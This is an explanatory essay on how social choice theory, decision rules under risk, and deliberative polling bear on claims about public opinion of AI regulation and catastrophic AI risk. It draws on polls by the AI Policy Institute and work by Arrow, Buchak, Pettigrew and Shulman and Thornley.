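Another way to find a public view is to hold a majority vote between every pair of options. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute did this with three policies. "No regulation" would place no requirements on AI systems and make users responsible for any illegal activity. "Regulatory guardrails", which the institute's report calls mandatory standards, would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks. A temporary ban would outlaw systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

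| Pairing | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78%–8% | 14% |
| Standards or ban | 66%–21% | 13% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63%–17% | 19% |

An option that beats every other option in such votes is called a Condorcet winner, and here it is mandatory standards. The order was the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation third.

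The institute described each policy in nearly identical words from one question to the next, which makes the comparison more reliable. The descriptions of standards and of no regulation are identical each time. The ban's description differs only at the end, where one version refers to "these systems" and the other to "these more powerful models". In all three questions, the published questionnaire lists the winning option second. If respondents saw the options in that order, it may have helped the winners slightly, but it is unlikely to explain leads of 45 points or more.

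A Condorcet winner doesn't have to be most people's favourite. If the same respondents answered all three questions, at least 44% preferred standards to both alternatives (78% + 66% − 100%), and at most 66% did. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes another poll, in which voters chose between four approaches at once, from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely, and 80% chose mandated standards, which included an oversight board to certify new models. The different wording makes the percentages hard to compare, but standards came first in both polls.

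Allowing regulated data centres was also the Condorcet winner in the institute's three questions about local data centres, though a much weaker one. It beat allowing unregulated data centres by 73% to 6%, but it beat a ban by only 47% to 38%. That nine-point lead is barely larger than its margin of error, which is about eight points if the poll's design effect was 1.85. Among Democrats, regulated data centres and the ban tied at 44%.

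### Cycles

Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Imagine three voters who rank the policies as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban | Standards | No regulation |
| Ben | Standards | No regulation | Ban |
| Carla | No regulation | Ban | Standards |

Carla thinks that standards would let the largest companies dominate the market, so she prefers either no regulation or a ban. Ana and Carla prefer the ban to standards, Ana and Ben prefer standards to no regulation, and Ben and Carla prefer no regulation to the ban. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can occur even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

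In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the group first chooses between the ban and standards, the ban wins and then loses to no regulation. If it first chooses between standards and no regulation, standards win and then lose to the ban. If it first chooses between no regulation and the ban, no regulation wins and then loses to standards. A pollster who asked about only one pair could truthfully report a two-thirds majority for any of the three policies.

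### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid this. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, who later co-led the panel on contingent valuation, showed that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In the version that is now standard, there are at least three options and at least two voters, and the rule has to turn their rankings into a public ranking. The conditions are:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
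2. The public ranking is complete and free of cycles.
3. If everybody prefers one option to another, it comes higher in the public ranking.
4. The public ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options can produce a cycle, as it does for Ana, Ben and Carla. Other rules avoid cycles but let a third option affect the ranking of two others.

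The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, is an example. Suppose three people rank the ban first, standards second and no regulation last, and two people rank standards first, no regulation second and the ban last. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, standards win by 7 points to the ban's 6. If the option of no regulation is removed and a first place now earns 1 point, the ban wins by 3 to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about the ban or standards.

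In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that results like Arrow's undermine the idea of a popular will. He thought that if the outcome depends on the rule and the order of votes, the winners can't claim to know what the people want. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare in practice, and he disputed Riker's historical examples. Arrow's proof doesn't settle this dispute, because it shows only that every rule can fail for some combination of rankings. How often people hold such combinations is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between issues.

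### Options on a line

The economist Duncan Black showed that cycles can't occur when people's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the options lie on a line, for example from no regulation through standards to a ban. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With these three options, this means that nobody ranks standards last.

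Black showed in 1948 that, in that case, the median voter's favourite can't lose a majority vote. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourite options. If her favourite is put against a stricter policy, she and everyone on the less strict side of her will vote for her favourite, and they are at least half of the voters. The same reasoning applies to any less strict policy.

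Carla's group has a cycle because she ranks standards last. Few of the AI Policy Institute's respondents can have done the same, since anyone who ranks standards last must prefer no regulation to standards, and only 8% chose no regulation when asked to pick between the two.

The answers in Study 1c are also numbers on a single scale. If participants prefer a collective figure closer to their own answer, the median would win a majority vote against any other figure. The median is therefore a better candidate than the mean for the majority's view, but the paper does not report it.

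People can disagree about AI on several questions at once, such as how fast companies should develop it and whether governments or companies should control it. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when policies differ in two or more ways, majority votes usually cycle, and someone who controls the order of votes can lead a group to almost any outcome.

### Majorities for the reasons but not the conclusion

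In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit examined a related problem about judgements rather than rankings. Suppose everybody agrees that the government should impose a pause if, and only if, AI could soon cause a catastrophe and governments could enforce a pause. The public consists of three groups of equal size.

| | AI could soon cause a catastrophe | Governments could enforce a pause | The government should impose a pause |
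|---|---|---|---|
| Worried and hopeful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worried but doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| Unworried | No | Yes | No |
| Share saying yes | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Two-thirds of people accept each reason for the pause, but two-thirds reject the pause itself. Each group's views are consistent, although the three majority verdicts together are not, a problem called the discursive dilemma. A campaigner who polled only on the reasons might conclude that the public wants a pause, even though most people have considered one and rejected it.

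List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts every combination of consistent individual judgements and treats all people equally and all propositions alike. One way out is to vote on the reasons and derive the conclusion from them. This makes the public's position coherent, but it would impose a pause that two-thirds oppose. Voting only on the conclusion respects what people want done but leaves the public without agreed reasons for its decision.

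If a third of the public wants an AI pause only to protect jobs, and another third wants one only to prevent human extinction, two-thirds support a pause, but neither reason has a majority. That may not matter for starting a pause, since voters often back a law for different reasons, but it matters more for ending one. The people worried about jobs might want to end it once workers have retrained, while those worried about extinction would want to wait until the technology is safe.

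### Judgements that conflict within one person

Questions about populations raise a difficulty that doesn't depend on disagreement. Here is a version of an argument that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Imagine three worlds, with the same happiness scale from −100 to +100 that Caviola and colleagues used:

- World A has 1 million people at +100.
- World B has the same million people at +100, and another 99 million at +1.
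- World C has 100 million people at +2.

B seems at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and makes nobody worse off. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, slightly higher total wellbeing (200 million instead of 199 million) and complete equality. Together these imply that C is better than A. But most people would say that a million blissful lives (A) are better than 100 million lives that are barely worth living (C). Each judgement is plausible on its own, but they can't all be true.

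Philosophers have tried to find a theory that avoids such conflicts. In 2000, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three modest conditions implies at least one of three conclusions most people would find hard to accept. One, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Another, the Sadistic Conclusion, is that adding unhappy people can be better than adding happy ones. Arrhenius later proved similar theorems from weaker conditions.

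Neither a better voting rule nor a larger sample can solve this problem. Even if everybody in the country accepted all the judgements about A, B and C, the public's view would still be inconsistent. One campaigner could cite some of the judgements to argue for a vast population, and another could cite the rest to argue for a small and happy one.

Caviola and colleagues mention Arrhenius's work and suggest two responses. Researchers could identify and discount intuitions that come from unreliable ways of thinking, or people could accept that they are conflicted and remain uncertain about which theory is right. If researchers discount some intuitions, the result depends on their judgement as well as the public's. Remaining uncertain is more faithful to what people said, but gives a government less guidance.

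### Strong minorities and mild majorities

Majority rule ignores how strongly people care. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 unit of welfare from faster AI development, and 40 would each lose 3 units. Faster development wins the vote 60 to 40, but the total loss is twice the total gain. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority cares much more than the majority. He doubted that any constitutional rule could reliably identify such cases, because nobody can observe intensity directly.

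The best argument for counting how strongly people feel is that a wrong decision does most harm to the people with most to lose. Counting intensity would also avoid Arrow's theorem, which assumes that the rule uses only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen showed that there are acceptable rules if one can compare gains and losses between people. But people can exaggerate their feelings if they know that strong feelings count for more. Someone may also feel strongly about a policy that hardly affects her, while a person whose job depends on it cares little. Rights protect particular interests, so they can protect some minorities without anyone measuring feelings.

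In the polls on AI oversight, majorities often hold stronger views than minorities, so the conflict is less sharp than in Dahl's problem. The AI Policy Institute found that 34% of likely voters were "mostly concerned" about AI and 22% "somewhat concerned", compared with 5% "mostly excited" and 13% "somewhat excited". Counting the stronger answers twice would raise the ratio of concern to excitement from about 3:1 to about 4:1. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that a majority (54.8%) strongly supported making companies disclose safety tests, and a further 34.4% supported it.

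An alarming belief doesn't always indicate a strong preference, however. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Some of the 25% may doubt that politicians can do anything about the risk. Giving the group extra weight because of what they fear would assume a demand they haven't made.

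### Who chooses the rule

Companies train chatbots partly on the judgements of people who compare pairs of answers, and those people disagree. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the field that Condorcet and Arrow helped to found. It could help developers decide whose judgements to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. They have to combine the judgements somehow, so it makes sense to choose a method whose strengths and weaknesses are known.

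Luise Ge and colleagues supported this case later in 2024 by showing that common methods of learning from comparisons can violate basic conditions, including Arrow's condition that an option everybody prefers should rank higher. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenged the goal of satisfying people's combined preferences. They argued that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

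A more general objection is that choosing a rule is itself a political decision. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* argues that designers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them before they can learn what society thinks. Asking the public to choose the rule doesn't avoid this, because someone would need a rule to count those answers. Polls involve the same decisions, and the pollster or campaigner usually makes them without a vote.

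The objection is weaker when different rules give the same result. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, standards win every pairwise vote. Adding up each option's percentages from its two pairings approximates a Borda count, which standards also win with 144, against 84 for the ban and 25 for no regulation. And if the same people answered all three questions, standards had the most first choices, because at most 21% could have put the ban first and at most 8% no regulation. These results cover only the three policies that the institute chose to include. In Study 1c, the result depends on the rule, because the mean gives suffering extra weight and the mode does not. Anyone who cites that study as the public's view needs to explain why they chose one figure over the other.

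## How much weight the worst outcomes should get

People can agree that an outcome would be terrible and still disagree about whether preventing it should come first. Most homeowners would call losing their house in a fire a disaster, but few spend a third of their income on fire protection. They also consider how likely a fire is, how much protection would help and what else the money could buy. Public views about the worst outcomes from AI can support a priority only when combined with similar judgments about likelihood, the effectiveness of prevention and other uses of the resources.

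### From badness to priority

Sotala and Gloor set three conditions for working on a risk. The outcome must be severe, it must have a reasonable probability, and work must be able to make it less likely or less severe. For work that makes an outcome less likely, these factors combine as a product:

expected gain = badness × probability × share of the risk removed

Preventing the outcome has priority if it would achieve more than spending the same money and attention elsewhere. The surveys on population ethics measure how bad people think outcomes are. Vinding's essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering does not estimate the probability of vast suffering or how far anyone could reduce it.

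The essay compares people's average answers to a view, explored by some philosophers, that each extra happy life adds less value than the last but each extra miserable life is as bad as the one before. Parfit thought that the badness of extra suffering never declines. He found declining value more plausible for extra pleasure, but eventually rejected that idea because of its implications.

For example, suppose n billion miserable lives have a value of −n, and n billion happy lives have a value of √n. With 1 billion people, misery and happiness have equal weight. With 10 trillion people (n = 10,000), the miserable lives count for −10,000 and the happy lives for 100, so misery has a hundred times the weight.

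Now suppose that a government can afford one of three programmes:

- The misery programme removes a thousandth of the risk of a future with 10 trillion miserable people.
- The extinction programme removes a thousandth of a 5% risk of extinction. If humanity survives, 10 trillion happy people will live.
- The health programme does as much good as preventing 8 million miserable lives.

The table gives each programme's expected gain, in millions of miserable lives prevented or the equivalent. To keep the sums simple, it leaves out the deaths of people alive when extinction occurs.

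| Probability of the miserable future | Misery programme | Extinction programme | Health programme | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 8 | Misery |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 8 | Misery |
| 0.05% | 5 | 5 | 8 | Health |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5 | 8 | Health |

The priority changes at a probability of 0.08%, although the values are the same in every row. A less effective programme reduces the gain just as a lower probability does. If the miserable future had a probability of 1% but the misery programme removed only a hundred-thousandth of the risk, the gain would again be 1 million.

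The larger the populations in both futures, the stronger the case for the misery programme. If both contained 10,000 times as many people, the programme would take priority at any probability above 0.0005%. The priority would then depend on whether anyone can tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.0001%. It would also depend on whether people's values follow the same curve at such sizes, which an experiment that stopped at 10 billion people can't show.

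### Extinction and vast suffering

People who put preventing vast suffering first may not rank preventing extinction anywhere near the top. For classical utilitarians, extinction lies halfway between a future with 10²⁰ happy people and one with 10²⁰ miserable people. But someone who is neutral about creating happy people will object to extinction mainly because it kills those already alive, and will consider the miserable future far worse.

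Sotala and Gloor compare this to the idea that some fates are worse than death. In one study they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed said that relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor also distinguish between futures where miserable people outnumber happy ones for a time and those where they do across all generations. Classical utilitarians might accept the first if enough happy people came later, but never the second. Because of such disagreements, Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other.

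Polls about AI often ask about extinction but seldom about risks of vast suffering (s-risks), so public fear of extinction isn't evidence that people prioritize preventing s-risks. Even people's views on extinction depend on what they imagine would follow. Parfit argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is far smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, because extinction also prevents all future generations from existing.

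In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people think extinction is uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that 23% of respondents did. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. This last group was given a new assumption about the future rather than a new moral argument, so their judgement of how bad extinction is depended partly on a forecast.

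### Three rules for one choice

Even people who agree on values and probabilities can disagree about how to combine them. Suppose a government must choose between developing a technology quickly (option A) and slowly (option B). Option A has a 99% chance of a result worth 100 and a 1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Option B is certain to give a result worth 80.

The expected value rule multiplies the value of each result by its probability and adds up the products. Option A scores 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 89, which beats 80. The case for this rule is that someone who follows it through many independent choices will probably do best overall. The main objection is that a large enough prize can outweigh almost anything, however unlikely the prize is.

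Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, compares two donations. The first has a 90% chance of giving ten children 70 more years of life each, or 630 expected years. The second lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million billion. If humanity could have more than 9 billion billion years of life ahead of it by avoiding extinction, the second donation is worth over 9,000 expected years. Someone following the expected value rule would therefore choose the second, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

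Maximin compares only the worst result of each option. It chooses B because 80 is better than −1,000, and would choose B even if the disaster had a probability of one in a trillion. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody could live by this rule. A New Yorker with a bad job would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash. John Rawls, who had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it suited only unusual situations in which people can't rely on probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options.

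The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule between the two, called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r represents a person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected value. With r(p) = p², improvements count for less, and option A scores

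−1,000 + 0.99² × 1,100 = 78.1

This is below 80, so the rule chooses B. The 1% chance of disaster has received a weight of about 2%.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice | Chooses A if the risk of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 89 | 80 | A | 1.8% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 78 | 80 | B | 0.9% |
| Maximin | −1,000 | 80 | B | No risk is low enough |

The main objection to Buchak's rule is that a series of cautious choices can leave people worse off whatever happens. Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher who can see 49 new species for certain at one reserve. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, with even chances. Being risk-averse, she chooses the 49. The next day she faces a similar choice, except that the risky reserve has 100 species only if the migration has started. She chooses the 49 again and ends up with 98 species,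 when the two risky reserves would have given her 100 whether or not the migration had started.

Pettigrew replies that someone who knows both choices are coming can plan for them together and pick the risky pair. A government makes thousands of decisions in separate departments, so it can't always plan for them together.

The table also shows why a survey can't easily reveal which rule people follow. A respondent who chooses B may be averse to risk, or may use expected value and think the disaster has a 5% chance.

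### Whose attitude to risk should count

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) argues from a principle about risk that the interests of the worse off should count for more. The principle, which Pettigrew quotes, is that when choosing for someone else, we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know that the person's own attitude is different. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance. But if most people would take a certain risk and a sizeable minority would not, Buchak thinks the majority's view isn't enough to justify taking the risk for the acquaintance.

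Suppose a poll found that 60% of the public would accept the dangers of fast AI development and 40% would not. If Buchak's principle extended to whole populations, the majority could not authorise the risk. But the principle protects people only from too much risk, not from too much caution. Someone with a disease that AI might help to cure could complain that the cautious policy ignored her interests.

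Critics also dispute Buchak's larger argument, which is based on what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that her approach recommends some choices that everyone affected would reject. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

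Pettigrew defends a weaker principle that gives cautious attitudes extra weight, but no veto, in decisions that could harm people. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers deciding whether to continue onto a dangerous stretch when she can't consult the others. He thinks she should turn back, even though five would go on and only three would turn back. But he also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations if the vast majority believe the benefits outweigh the dangers, even though some reasonable people disagree.

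Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. In their example, Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk. Each would rather have a small benefit for certain than risk getting nothing for a slim chance of a large one. But when they will probably get nothing either way, each prefers a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. A government can choose between two policies.

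| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Ann | Small | Small | Small |
| First policy, Bob | Large | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy, Ann | Large | Nothing | Small |
| Second policy, Bob | Small | Small | Nothing |

Both people prefer their prospects under the first policy. Yet whatever happens, the two policies produce the same benefits and differ at most in who gets which benefit, so an impartial government seems to have no reason to favour either. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't reflect people's best interests. But they allow a possible exception, which matters more for a democratic mandate than their general conclusion does. Elected representatives act on their constituents' behalf, so they might have to respect their constituents' attitudes to risk.

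Some governments and treaties adopt a precautionary principle, which in its strong forms requires regulating any activity that might cause serious harm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong forms forbid every option, including regulation, because regulation can also cause harm. A pause in AI development might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay medical treatments or let a less careful country take the lead.

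In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein defended maximin for a limited set of cases, in which policymakers can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. Whether AI is such a case is disputed, because researchers assign probabilities to an AI catastrophe but disagree widely about them.

### From risk aversion to extinction

Pettigrew also uses Buchak's rule to conclude that risk-averse donors should support a peaceful end to humanity, which few people would accept. He supposes that a long happy future would be as good as a long miserable one would be bad. He gives the happy future a probability of one in a million and the miserable one a probability of one in a billion, and considers a mediocre or short happy future by far the most likely. A charity that works for the long happy future raises the probability of that future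 by three in 10 billion, but it also raises the probability of the miserable one by one in 10 billion, because it may secure humanity's survival without securing its happiness.

If donors go by expected value, they should support this charity, since the gain is three times the loss. But with r(p) = p^1.5, a small increase in the probability of the miserable future counts a thousand times as much as an equal increase in the probability of the happy one, so donors should prefer a charity that works for painless extinction. This conclusion requires only moderate caution, about enough to make someone prefer 36 new species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none.

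The result depends on how unlikely Pettigrew assumes the happy future to be. If he raised its probability to 50% and lowered only that of the mediocre future, the same cautious donor should support the charity that works for happiness. He calls his probabilities very speculative, and a survey of people's attitudes to risk would not supply better ones.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that someone who fears a long miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two ways of reducing that risk are equally effective, they think it is better to choose the one that makes a good future more likely over the one that makes extinction more likely. They also argue that nobody could bring about extinction by voluntary means, and that the realistic ways, such as war or reckless development of AI, would make a miserable future more likely. In a later version of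 his paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Pettigrew says he is agnostic about what to conclude.

### Aversion to catastrophes and dread

Pettigrew assumes that because most people are cautious about risks to themselves, public decisions should be cautious too. Evidence on how people judge risks to whole groups complicates this inference. Suppose a village of 100 people faces either a 1% chance of an accident that kills everyone or an accident that is certain to kill one villager, picked at random. Each villager's risk of death is 1% in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is one. Someone who is averse to catastrophes as such will prefer the second case.

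Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed studies of such choices in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017) and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. One possible explanation is that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and the first case offers a 99% chance that nobody dies. Fairness can also conflict with avoiding catastrophes. Giving each of 100 villagers an independent 1% risk of death may be fairer than having one named villager die, but it creates a 26% chance of two or more deaths.

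These studies mostly concern accidents that leave the rest of society intact, so they provide little evidence about how people view extinction, which would also prevent all future generations from existing. They do suggest that a government can't assume its citizens want it to give large disasters extra weight.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated hazards on many characteristics. Two factors explained most of the differences between hazards. "Dread" covered hazards that seemed uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed, and "unknown" covered new and poorly understood ones. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings of risk followed annual deaths more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities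 and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

Slovic didn't regard dread as simply a mistake, since people may reasonably object more to a danger a company imposes on them than to one they choose, even if both kill equally many. Sunstein agrees that such concerns can matter but emphasizes error more, especially what he calls probability neglect. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Someone who reacts this way to advanced AI may want equally strong protection whether disaster is likely or very unlikely.

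Either account could explain the same survey answer. A lower estimate of the danger shouldn't change a respondent's mind if she wants AI regulated because nobody asked her permission to build it, but it should if her reason is that she pictures a disaster and ignores its probability.

### Values from the public and probabilities from experts

It would be attractive to have the public decide how bad each outcome is and experts estimate how likely it is, but most surveys don't measure the two separately. Suppose two people both say that preventing an AI catastrophe should be a top priority. One thinks it has a 20% chance of happening and rates its badness at 50. The other thinks it has a 0.1% chance and rates its badness at 10,000. Probability times badness is 10 for both. If experts put the probability at 1%, the first person's figure falls to 0.5 and the second person's rises to 100, a difference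 that a poll recording only their original answers would not reveal.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks separately. The risks ranged from bias to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened.

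The researchers argue that policy should balance efforts across all classes of risk. Their results support taking each class seriously, but not dividing effort evenly, because the researchers didn't ask how much a given effort would reduce each risk. If one risk is cheap to reduce and another is nearly impossible to influence, spending equally on both would waste money.

Ratings of "impact" also mix values with factual predictions. Someone who rates a terrorist attack with AI weapons as highly damaging may be predicting many deaths, or may care more than others about each death. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that disagreement about impact calls for studying how a risk causes its effects, which is a factual question. To isolate values, a survey would have to describe the consequences fully and then ask how bad they would be.

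The experts' views have weaknesses as evidence too. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and offered each a $50 gift card, but only 120 agreed to take part. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether voters exaggerate the risks or experts play them down, perhaps because the experts' own work may contribute to them.

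Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability to AI causing human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century. They note that researchers in an earlier survey gave very different answers after small changes in wording. Experts can therefore supply a range of probabilities, but the public or its representatives still have to decide how cautiously to act within it.

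### Cost-benefit analysis instead of longtermism

Shulman and Thornley propose a way to prevent catastrophes that doesn't depend on the public's views about distant populations. They compare strong longtermist policy with policy based on cost-benefit analysis. Strong longtermist policy assumes that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Cost-benefit analysis compares the total amount citizens would pay for a policy's benefits with the policy's cost.

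The calculation starts with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages people receive for dangerous jobs, so their estimates reflect choices more than stated preferences. European agencies tend to use surveys.

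Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at about 1.85% over a decade. They then consider a package of measures, mostly against pandemics, that would cost less than $400 billion and reduce this risk by at least 0.1 percentage points:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
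2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

Even on these cautious assumptions, with a reduction of 0.5 points, a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the package's benefits are more than 20 times its cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, so the case doesn't depend on the value of future generations.

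The least certain number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. It rests on Shulman and Thornley's judgement that, in a large imagined set of worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On the cautious assumptions, the package would fail if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

The same method applies to slowing AI, which isn't part of the package. Under the cautious assumptions, a pause that cost the United States $3 trillion would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 0.46 percentage points to justify its cost. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century implies roughly 1% per decade, so the pause would have to remove nearly half of a decade's AI risk. Under the more generous assumptions about lives and discounting, a reduction of about 0.19 points would be enough. Majority support for a pause doesn't settle which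 figures are right.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a strong longtermist policy would be "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice is worthwhile to reduce the risk of it even slightly. A government might have to raise taxes steeply and cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation, and most citizens would withdraw their support. Basing policy on cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it would seldom require people to pay much more than the benefits are worth to them.

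This claim is about what voters would tolerate, and voters can tolerate a policy they never authorised. It also allows longtermists to try to persuade people. Shulman and Thornley want governments to count altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters for survivors of a catastrophe. Longtermists could publicly argue that people should be willing to pay more, but they shouldn't press the government to spend more than people are willing to pay.

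The main calculation concerns deaths, so it captures little about s-risks. It would give almost no weight to a future in which AI causes vast suffering without killing anyone alive today. Altruistic willingness to pay could reflect public concern about such futures. To measure it, researchers would have to ask what people would pay to reduce a stated risk of vast suffering by a stated amount, and none of the surveys Vinding cites included that question.

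## What deliberation changes

Respondents to an ordinary poll rarely hear the best arguments on both sides before they answer. Someone might support a pause in AI development until she learns how governments would have to enforce it, or oppose one until she hears what researchers fear. If a few hours of learning and discussion would change many people's answers, a government that acts on their first answers may do something they would not want after deliberating. Some political theorists therefore think a mandate needs considered opinion, the views people hold after weighing the arguments. An article in Colorado Politics (2026) describes this process as both acquiring information and judging the merits of the arguments.

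Elections do not require voters to deliberate. A ballot cast on a whim counts as much as one considered for months, and few people conclude from this that elected governments lack authority. But almost every adult citizen can vote in an election, and the law settles in advance what the result will decide. A poll has neither feature, so its claim to authority depends more on the quality of the answers.

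### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. He held the first in Britain in 1994, when about 300 people spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

A deliberative poll normally goes as follows:

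1. The organisers invite a random sample of the population, so that the group resembles the public and does not consist of enthusiasts.
2. Participants answer a first survey before they study the subject.
3. They receive a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with different views check it for balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator keeps anyone from dominating and encourages quiet members to speak.
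5. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts who disagree with one another answers them in front of everybody.
6. Participants answer the first survey's questions again, in private. They don't have to reach agreement.
7. A control group of similar people answers both surveys without deliberating.

The control group is there because opinions can change between two surveys for other reasons, such as a news story. Researchers subtract its change from that of the participants:

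effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

A citizens' assembly also brings together people chosen by lot, but they usually meet for longer and finish by agreeing on recommendations. Members can therefore propose something that no pollster thought to ask about. But having to agree on a text puts pressure on dissenters and can hide how many members held each view. Political scientists call both kinds of group mini-publics.

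### Meta's forums on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta sponsored a deliberative poll on how chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals in software-moderated online groups.

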